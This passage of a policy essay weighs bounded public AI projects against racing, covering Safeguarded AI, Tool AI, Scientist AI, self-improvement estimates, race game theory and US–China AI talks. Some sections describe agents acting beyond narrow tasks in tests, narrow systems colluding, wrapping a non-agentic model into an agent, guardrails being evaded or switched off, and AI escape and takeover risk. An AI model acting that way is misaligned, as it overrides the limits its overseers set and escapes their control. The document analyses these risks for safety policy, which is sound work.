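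Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, explicitly shifted the programme's focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann, who had taken over as director while Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser, made the change because she judged that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Proofs have a better practical record in cybersecurity. Ammann points to DARPA's HACMS programme, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs used to take too much skilled labour for most software, but AI may reduce the amount needed. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power and water systems. The current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites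 teams to build critical software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each verified system. The first deadline was 31 October 2026, with decisions due a month later.

The original programme would have restricted what an AI could control. The new plan is probably more useful in the short term, but it restricts only which code people accept from AI agents, and leaves the agents as general and autonomous as their developers make them. Ammann assumes that agents can speed up this work without anyone trusting them blindly, but concedes that how much they help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

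### Tool AI

Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI each specify one design, while Tool AI is a rule that would apply to any system. Anthony Aguirre proposed it in 2025, and Max Tegmark supports it. Both are physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute. The rule would let developers build a system that is highly autonomous, highly general or highly capable, or any two of these, but not all three. The table applies the rule to three kinds of system.

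| System | Highly autonomous? | Highly general? | Highly capable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that designs proteins on request | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Coding agent built on a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Research assistant that answers questions in any field | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The protein model easily satisfies the rule, though someone could still use it to design a toxin. The rule is aimed at systems that people can't control, so a government would need other laws to deal with misuse.

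Coding agents are the hardest case because many people already find them useful. The project to translate old software into Rust would rely on them. A developer could try to comply by training a system that can only translate C into Rust, which could then work autonomously at a very high standard. But giving a general agent only that task would not make the agent narrow. In several cases in 2026, agents given narrow tasks in tests acted outside those tasks, which is evidence that a narrow task does not limit the means an agent will use.

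The research assistant complies with the rule only while people take the actions. If a laboratory connected the same model to its equipment and let it run experiments for a week, the system would break the rule even though the model had not changed. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how people use a system as well as what the developer released.

Several permitted systems might also combine to form a forbidden one. For example, a narrow agent that runs laboratory robots could take its instructions from the research assistant. Bengio and colleagues are not very worried about narrow agents such as self-driving cars, as long as both their knowledge and their actions are restricted, but they warn that narrow systems could collude.

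The weakest part of the rule is the word "highly". All three properties come in degrees, so a developer would have a strong incentive to argue that its product fell just below the threshold. A state project could set its own limits, such as a maximum number of actions the system may take without human approval and a list of fields in which it may outperform experts. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would be easier to enforce than an instruction to build safe AI.

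### Turning answers into actions

Bengio and colleagues describe the most serious objection to their own proposal, which is that someone could use a short program to turn Scientist AI into an agent. The program prompts the model for what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. Because the program supplies the goal and the memory, it no longer matters much that the model lacks them.

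Limiting the model to probabilities slows this but does not prevent it. The program could list a hundred possible actions, ask the model how likely each was to succeed, and choose the best. It would need a source of good ideas for the list, which LawZero's current design includes. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a generator that produces ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them.

Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the chance of harm is too high. This guardrail should stop an ordinary customer from getting harmful answers through a company's website, but not a thief who had copied the model, or a government that owned the model and decided to switch the guardrail off. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough, and also call for security, regulation and international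 treaties.

Scientist AI still has value despite this objection. A system that has no goals unless someone adds them is safer than one that might acquire them in training, because an accidental loss of control is less likely. The remaining danger comes from the people who control the system, and a state project is especially exposed to it. A defence ministry might have both the authority to demand the model and a reason to run it in a loop as an agent. The project's charter would need to specify who may hold the weights and who may connect the system to anything that acts. A promise that the model itself has no goals would give a foreign government little reassurance.

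### What the specification misses

As with secure code, a proof about a physical system is only as good as its specification. If the engineers forgot to mention hospitals in the specification, the battery controller might keep the grid stable by cutting power to a district that contains one, and the proof would still be valid. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the central problems of AI safety, and say that researchers have observed it in existing systems.

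They suggest using several specifications at once, and models that deliberately overestimate what could go wrong. Scientist AI's averaging serves a similar purpose, since it considers many interpretations of an instruction instead of choosing one. ARIA is funding ways for people to examine specifications, such as software that shows them unexpected cases the current wording would allow. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, humans will most need to check the specifications and assumptions.

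How well proofs of safety work depends heavily on the system. A firewall's designers can state fairly precisely which messages it should let through, although an attacker might exploit their assumptions about the hardware. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm to a patient or a society. Proofs are therefore most promising for components with a clear job, and a government should be sceptical of anyone who offers to prove that a general-purpose AI is safe.

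### The price of the limits

All three proposals give up some performance. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that part of this loss is unavoidable, using a theorem about guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run. If "dangerous" describes what a program does, no algorithm can both block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A finite blacklist does even worse, because it will always miss some dangerous programs.

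A guardrail that rejects every program without a valid proof should still avoid the worse kind of mistake, which is approving a program that breaks the specification. But it will also reject some good programs whose proofs nobody has found. That is acceptable for a controller in a power station, but would probably be intolerable for an office assistant that constantly has to improvise.

Scientist AI has a different drawback. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it supervises, or the agent may find a way around it. A guardrail for the best agents would then have to be a frontier system itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most safety-by-design approaches either avoid neural networks or depart substantially from how leading models are usually trained. LawZero might therefore have to reach the frontier by a less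 familiar route, and C$300 million is less than 1% of what the Centre for Future Generations thought a competitive European institution would cost over three years.

Supporters of Scientist AI expect to recover some of this. Bengio and colleagues think a system that first learns how the world works would need much less real data than current models, and that more computing power would make its answers both more accurate and safer. Neither claim has been tested at frontier scale. Dalrymple argues that in fields where mistakes are very expensive, companies can't use AI at all without guarantees, so a limited system would compete with human operators and older software instead of the best unrestricted model. This argument seems right for power grids and medical devices, where buyers already pay for reliability. It is much weaker for software development and military planning, where an unrestricted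 agent is available and a rival may already be using it.

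## Whether a bounded project can keep up with a race

Critics of bounded missions can present LawZero's small budget as an example of a general weakness. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI capability compounds, because better AI helps people build the next generation faster.
2. The leader can turn a growing lead into a decisive advantage.
3. A bounded project gives up capability that a project with a race mandate would pursue.
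4. A state that relies on a bounded project therefore loses.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, summarised a paper from autumn 2026 by Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The paper cites Anthropic's report that in August its systems did 26% of the company's AI research and development with people giving only general direction, up from about 1% earlier in the year. It argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop frontier models.

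A much larger workforce does not guarantee runaway progress, because good ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. If this loop is strong enough, progress accelerates even when the number of researchers and chips stays fixed.

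They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points. At 15% per point, that makes research about 1% more productive, which is just enough to maintain the pace of discovery. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Each 1% improvement would then make research only about 0.6% more productive, and progress would gradually slow unless companies kept adding researchers and chips.

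The 9% figure is a rough calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising. In surveys, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic put the gain at about four times for its Mythos Preview model. Both figures are self-reported and hard to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a note on an earlier version of the paper in which two of its authors said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They considered several bottlenecks, including data and computing power for experiments, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

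Other estimates differ widely. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most extreme kind of growth also requires the time each loop takes to shrink rapidly towards zero. That seems difficult while training runs and experiments take weeks.

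The strongest recent evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's own index, so outsiders cannot check the result. The same article cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but each unit of progress was costing more. After METR's report, several forecasters shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought this was mostly a late response to what the companies had already disclosed. He put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

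It seems fairly clear that AI is speeding up AI research. We don't yet know whether this process can sustain itself, but the chance is high enough that a government should not assume it can't.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Compounding does not always widen a lead. Suppose a follower stays four months behind. If capability doubles every year on some chosen scale, the leader is always about 26% ahead. If progress accelerates until capability doubles every month, the same four months make the leader 16 times as capable. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the unresolved part of the first.

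Developers trailing the leaders kept up reasonably well until early 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it narrowed even though the best models were improving quickly.

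AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later test supports the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Moonshot's model was the best open-weight one yet at this kind of work but did much worse than the leading American models. The American lead may therefore be growing in at least one militarily useful skill.

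A country also has to turn better AI into power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at AI research without getting equally good at running factories or designing aircraft. In another post, Noahpinion points out that daily life and employment have changed little so far, despite the boom in data centres.

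The lack of economic upheaval is only weak evidence against a decisive advantage. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests that companies might concentrate on automating their own research before they transform anything else, so most people would learn of a rapid acceleration late. In the paper that InfoCom described, Hinton and his co-authors warn that a small lead could become decisive for a company or a state. They also think the mere prospect of this could cause an international conflict. If so, a mandate to race could expose a country to attack before its lead was large enough to protect it.

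### What a bounded project gives up

The third premise is flawed because a project can use the best AI without developing it. The Rust translation project, for example, would lose little or nothing by renting models instead of developing its own. A project such as LawZero gives up more because it limits what its systems can do.

The conclusion also depends on what it means for a state to "rely on" a bounded project. The United States can fund a modest dataset while its companies build frontier models. Limiting the public project does not limit the companies, so the country gives up much less capability than the project does. Whether Washington should also restrain the companies is a separate decision.

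A country with no leading AI company has less to fall back on, but a mandate to race might not help it either. A country that would probably finish fifth would pay for the race without getting the decisive advantage meant to justify the cost. Its realistic alternatives are an alliance with a leader, a project that makes it less vulnerable to a leader, or an international agreement. The argument against bounded missions is strongest for a state that could plausibly win but has no private developers who could win for it, though it is hard to name such a state.

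### Rank and sufficiency

Two standards are useful for judging whether a project can keep up. A rank standard requires it to at least match its rivals, while a sufficiency standard requires only that it be good enough for its assigned job. The table applies both standards to several missions, including some of the challenges that the White House added to Genesis in July 2026.

| Mission | What success depends on | Effect of a better model abroad |
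|---|---|---|
| Build a dataset on childhood cancers | Coverage and accuracy of the records | None, or helpful if its users share their findings |
| Search over 150 petabytes of NASA data for discoveries | Whether scientists can confirm the findings | None, unless being first matters |
| Translate old code into Rust | Tests passed before attackers exploit the old version | Brings the deadline forward |
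| Protect hospitals from an attacker with a frontier model | Finding and repairing flaws before the attacker uses them | Makes the job harder |
| Warn a government about the newest models | Access to those models and reliable tests | Creates more to test |
| Restore American leadership in microelectronics | Position relative to other countries | May turn success into failure |

A disease dataset is the clearest case of sufficiency because, as with OpenBind, a better foreign model would make the data more valuable.

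Cyber defence lies between the two standards, because a defender must keep pace with its attackers but need not be first in the world. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with early access to the best closed models have four to seven months before criminals may be able to download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

Better AI will not always help defenders use that time well. Most hospitals install patches so slowly that they would miss the deadline even with the best model, while organisations outside health care would usually meet it. But an attacker that has its own frontier model, such as a hostile intelligence agency, would not have to wait for one it could download. A defender limited to older models is at a disadvantage against that attacker, so a government that describes the project as sufficient should say whom it is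 meant to stop.

### A project built on open-weight models

A government that wants AI agents to repair public software might choose open-weight models so that no supplier can withdraw them. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Researchers also track the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* puts the long-run doubling time of that length at seven months and the most recent doubling at four months.

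The length of task the project's model can handle, as a share of the frontier's, is 2^(−lag/doubling time). If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, the share is one half, so the project's model would handle eight-hour tasks if the best closed model could handle 16-hour ones. Other plausible figures change the share considerably.

| Lag | Doubling time | Task length compared with the frontier |
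|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 4 months | 50% |
| 7 months | 4 months | 30% |
| 8 months | 4 months | 25% |

The seven-month lag comes from AISI's longest tests, which are simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one of them, a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, the best open-weight model got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its shorter tests because it simulated few networks. The eight-month figure reflects the estimate in *How far behind are open models* that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the post, the gap could also be overstated, because outside companies that host open-weight models may run them badly.

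These figures are only illustrative, because the lag and the doubling time measure different things. Epoch AI measured the four-month lag on an index of general capability, and a model four months behind on that index could be further behind on long tasks. The lag can also look longer on the index itself. The average gap was eight points, and OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

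Whether half the task length is enough depends on the project's job. If a typical repair takes a person four hours, the eight-hour model is already sufficient. If it takes 12 hours, the project could divide the work into smaller pieces or wait about ten weeks for a better open-weight model, assuming the trend continued. As long as the lag stays at four months, the project will be able to do anything in four months' time that the frontier can do today. That delay is modest for a scientific programme but could be disastrous during a cyberattack.

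### Comparing the spending

No bounded project comes close to matching the large technology companies in money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, whose combined plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October.

| Spender | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four companies | $720–740 billion | 2026 | Data centres, chips, power, networks and other fixed assets |
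| European blueprint | €30–35 billion | First three years | Chips, buildings, energy and staff |
| Genesis | Over $5 billion | Several years | Research awards, datasets and facilities |

The four companies will spend about $2 billion a day. At that rate, the Genesis commitments announced in July would last two and a half days, and the European blueprint's whole budget would last between two and three weeks. So neither project could win on scale, and a European laboratory hoping to lead would need a much cheaper method.

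The comparison is much weaker evidence of whether the projects can do narrower jobs. Only part of the companies' money goes into training frontier models. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) explains that it also pays for cloud capacity that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent to customers, and for Meta's social media services. A public project could be one of those customers. But the total leaves out researchers' salaries and other developers' spending. The Genesis figure includes data and facilities that a company could not easily buy, and the value of Genesis to science may have little to do with its cost.

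The companies may not be able to keep increasing their spending either. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $497 billion, almost all of the $498 billion in cash from their operations. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) adds that AI is eroding some of the older businesses that pay for it. A downturn would make it easier for public projects to catch up, but could also take away models and computing credits they depend on.

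Reddel and Pataki, who argue for a European institution, warn that catching up will only get more expensive the longer Europe waits. That is probably true of matching the leaders, because they keep buying more chips. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls over time. In AISI's tests, one DeepSeek model performed about as well on short cyber tasks as a Claude model released five months earlier. On tasks that both solved every time, the DeepSeek model cost $0.28 per task and the Claude model $12.50, at advertised prices. A government that can tolerate a short delay may therefore get a model good enough for its needs at a small fraction of what the first buyers paid.

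### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

Racing might still be a mistake for a country that could afford it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to show how competition encourages developers to neglect safety.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

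A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They considered three cases.

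- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth se. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), with a maximum of 1.
- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks.
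- **Every team knows every capability.** The most capable team wins. If its lead over the second team is Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, so a close race is more dangerous.

With μ = 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
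| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, so the pattern is more informative. Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does making skill more important. Having fewer teams usually helps, except in some cases where teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. That is one reason to worry that a 2020 survey, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. The most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous, since teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

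### What happens when a state declines to race

Every team in the model has to race, but the payoffs imply that a team that cannot win could do better by leaving, if it were able to. Suppose three states have known capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, with e = 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead of the second state, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 40%. The second state cannot win, and its expected payoff is 0.5 × 40%, or 0.2. If it leaves, the leader's nearest rival is 0.6 behind, so the leader chooses complete safety and the second state's payoff rises to 0.5.

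The decision is harder for a state that does not yet know whether it is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's average payoff in the model as the probability of a safe outcome multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. With two teams, μ = 1 and capabilities that become public once the race starts, a state does better by leaving if e is below about 0.7 and by racing, despite the danger, if e is higher. With five teams and e = 0.5, leaving lowers its payoff from 0.197 to 0.194 because the other four keep racing.

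The argument about decisive advantage amounts to claiming that e is close to 1. Leaders who believe that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe have a reason to race even when the odds are terrible. This suggests two useful jobs for bounded projects. Defences that protect a country from a more advanced rival would lower e, because losing would matter less. Research that makes safe systems cheaper or faster to build would reduce the advantage of skimping on safety.

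Declining to race helps only if rivals believe that the government has done so. A government that announced a bounded mission while training frontier models in a secret laboratory would still be a competitor, and suspicion alone could have the same effect. The race model also omits much that matters to a real state. It assumes one finish line and one winner, and that the losers cannot rent the winner's AI or copy it four months later. Both possibilities make staying out more attractive than the model implies.

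Later models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe slows developers down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe would hurt every player equally whoever caused it, so it cancels out of each player's decision and they race however bad it would be. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose their speed from a continuous range, and finds that a higher risk makes them more likely to hold back together. Faster progress on safety also makes this more likely, but the companies can still both race even when that progress is very fast.

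*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race whose outcome depends on the maximum risk of losing everything through unsafe development. In the simplest version, two players must always develop safely or always unsafely. If the maximum risk is below about 52%, racing unsafely is the only equilibrium. Between 52% and 92%, both can be safe or both unsafe, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 92%, safety is the only equilibrium. A government can't rely on danger alone to restrain its rivals, but in the middle range a credible promise to hold back could change the result. The paper also found that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a concern for state projects with race mandates because most of them would start from behind.

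### Depending on models from the race

Many bounded projects, including DARPA's cyber contest and parts of Genesis, can keep up because they use what the race produces. This spares the public from paying for another frontier laboratory, but it also gives the suppliers some control over whether the projects can continue.

A project can rent a closed model or download an open-weight one. The rented model is usually stronger, but its owner can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. A government can also cut off foreign users, as the United States did in 2026. Reddel and Pataki quote Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who warned that Europe could become "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad".

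AISI points out that downloaded models avoid several of these problems. An agency can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to the task, and keep it indefinitely. But the agency has to supply its own safeguards and has no guarantee of a better version next year. Most of the leading open-weight models that Epoch AI lists are Chinese, so a Western government would still depend on a foreign company for upgrades. A sensible charter for a critical service would require staff to test a downloaded backup regularly on the project's own tasks, even if they normally rented a better model.

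A supporter of racing could reply that bounded projects are free riders, because they would have no better models to rent if every country stopped funding or permitting frontier development. Bounded projects do depend on that development, but this does not give any one country a reason to join the race. For defensive projects, a slower race would also mean that attackers improved more slowly. Projects whose current models are not yet good enough would lose the most.

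A scientific project can reduce its dependence by training a specialised model, if that model does the science better. AlphaFold is the best precedent, and CERN expects the same of Flare. Specialised models seem most promising where researchers have a large, consistent dataset and want to make one kind of prediction. They can also be small enough for a public laboratory to train and keep.

General models have the advantage when the work involves reading papers, writing code or choosing the next experiment. They have also improved very quickly in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, says that a model in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that a later one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the hardest in mathematics, in 88 hours. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can often check the answer, while a biologist still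 has to run the experiment.

It is unclear which kind of model does better science overall, and many projects will need both. The White House plans to combine physics-informed models with AI agents for its space data. In such an arrangement, a public laboratory could own the specialised model and rent the agent, which would be easier to replace. If the supplier withdrew, the project would keep its most distinctive scientific asset, though its researchers might work more slowly for a while.

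## Whether governments adopt bounded missions and hold to them

A project that could do its job during a race still needs a government that will fund it and not change its mission. Governments have been fairly willing to pay. Britain funds OpenBind, DARPA ran its cyber contest, and Canada and Germany have promised money to LawZero. Governments have been much less willing to accept limits that would require them to give something up, such as a ceiling on capability, and the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, has made staying ahead its official policy.

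### The demand for American leadership

The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the January 2025 executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. That policy has no end point, because a country can always extend its lead or lose it. The White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the aim that the United States should continue "to dominate globally".

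Despite its title, the order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), only changed official terminology. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" in official communications as far as the law permits, and describes this as an attempt to repair AI's poor public image. The new term may still do some harm abroad, because it makes ordinary research sound like an attempt to build AI that surpasses people.

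Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" (Riley, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, 2026) and that the president wanted a group to make sure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" (Bloomberg, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*). He had already told CNBC that no American should consider a coordinated slowdown a good strategy.

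The Force's first assignment is much more bounded than its purpose. It has 120 days to write a report, which is due in early February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. The Hindustan Times lists the report's subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

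Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted that charter at its first meeting on 15 October. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* adds that a council of science advisers led by David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, will study the risks with help from Nobel laureates. Separate committees will work on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For now the Force is relying on existing law to make companies behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026) in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*.

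None of these documents creates a government laboratory to build the most powerful AI. The administration leaves that to private companies and tries to help them. It can therefore fund bounded science and defence projects without giving up anything, since the companies are still racing to build the most powerful AI. Such projects are weak evidence that a government would choose a bounded mission if it couldn't also have the most powerful AI.

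### Slowing down is a different demand

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He still thinks that declining to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. His co-founder Jack Clark made a similar case in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). Clark wants common safety standards and outside scrutiny, but he also wants the United States to keep its lead over China, partly by restricting chip exports.

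Sacks replied that companies worried about their unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. This is true, and Clark said Anthropic had done so several times, though he did not say what it had slowed or for how long. But one company's pause does little to reduce the pressure on the others, which is Clark's point, and it does nothing to restrain a government.

Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, made a more alarmed argument in November. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now. His remedies include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

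These proposals concern what developers should do, and people who support them may have no interest in a bounded public project. Segerie, for example, wants a pause and considers a shared laboratory a distraction. The Trump administration, conversely, rejects a slowdown but pays for a database of RNA structures. Buterin would fund public defences immediately and keep a pause in reserve.

The two demands do support each other in one practical way. Amodei says that people must use the time gained from a slowdown wisely. Repairing hospital software and developing reliable safety tests would both be good uses of that time. If nobody funds this work, a year's delay may leave society about as exposed as before.

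### What the voters said

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats both houses of Congress, but the result was not a mandate for bounded projects. In the NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the poll combined the two subjects. Someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could give the same answer as someone who feared losing control of AI or wanted the United States to build faster. The Straits Times nevertheless treats the election as a sign of AI's unpopularity, which is plausible.

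A poll that tested support for a bounded mission would have to mention the tradeoffs. It might ask whether the government should spend $5 billion on AI for medical research if that meant spending less on military AI, and whether respondents would change their answer if China were ahead. Buterin's informal polls at least made respondents choose between a delay and a monopoly, but they reached mainly his own followers.

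The new majorities may do more to hold a project to its mission than to create one. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate technology companies' dealings with the administration. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already objected that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A president can rewrite the mission of a body that exists only by presidential decision. If Congress put the mission into law, a later president could not change it without Congress, though Trump would first have to sign the law or Congress override his veto.

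### Talks with China

An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, could make restraint easier for both. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

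The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plan in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. He said he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

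At the meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described the limit at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only "major" military actions. An autonomous drone that attacks a single truck might break the first version but comply with the second. Both versions would limit how armies use AI, but not what the two countries may build.

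The United States and China kept competing around the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that might restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

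The exchange on testing could become a bounded joint project more easily than the other parts. Two governments could agree to develop one test, for example of whether a model tries to escape from an isolated computer, and check that it gives the same result in both countries. Neither would have to show the other its best model. An incident channel would also be useful, but it depends on each government admitting a problem when it has most reason to hide it.

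### Who gains from each mission

AI companies gain a lot when their government wants to lead in AI. Mint's *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* explains that the laboratories expect most of the benefits of advanced AI to go to whoever develops it first, and assume others would continue if they stopped. The same argument helps them in Washington. In 2025 OpenAI told the administration that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unlimited data while American companies could not train on copyrighted material, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports. Both requests may have been reasonable, but they would also have helped the companies commercially.

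Companies can also profit from bounded projects. A scientific programme buys computing and introduces thousands of researchers to a company's models. Among bounded projects, companies have most reason to resist a safety laboratory that wants to inspect their models, because inspections would take their time, put their secrets at risk and might find a problem that delays a product.

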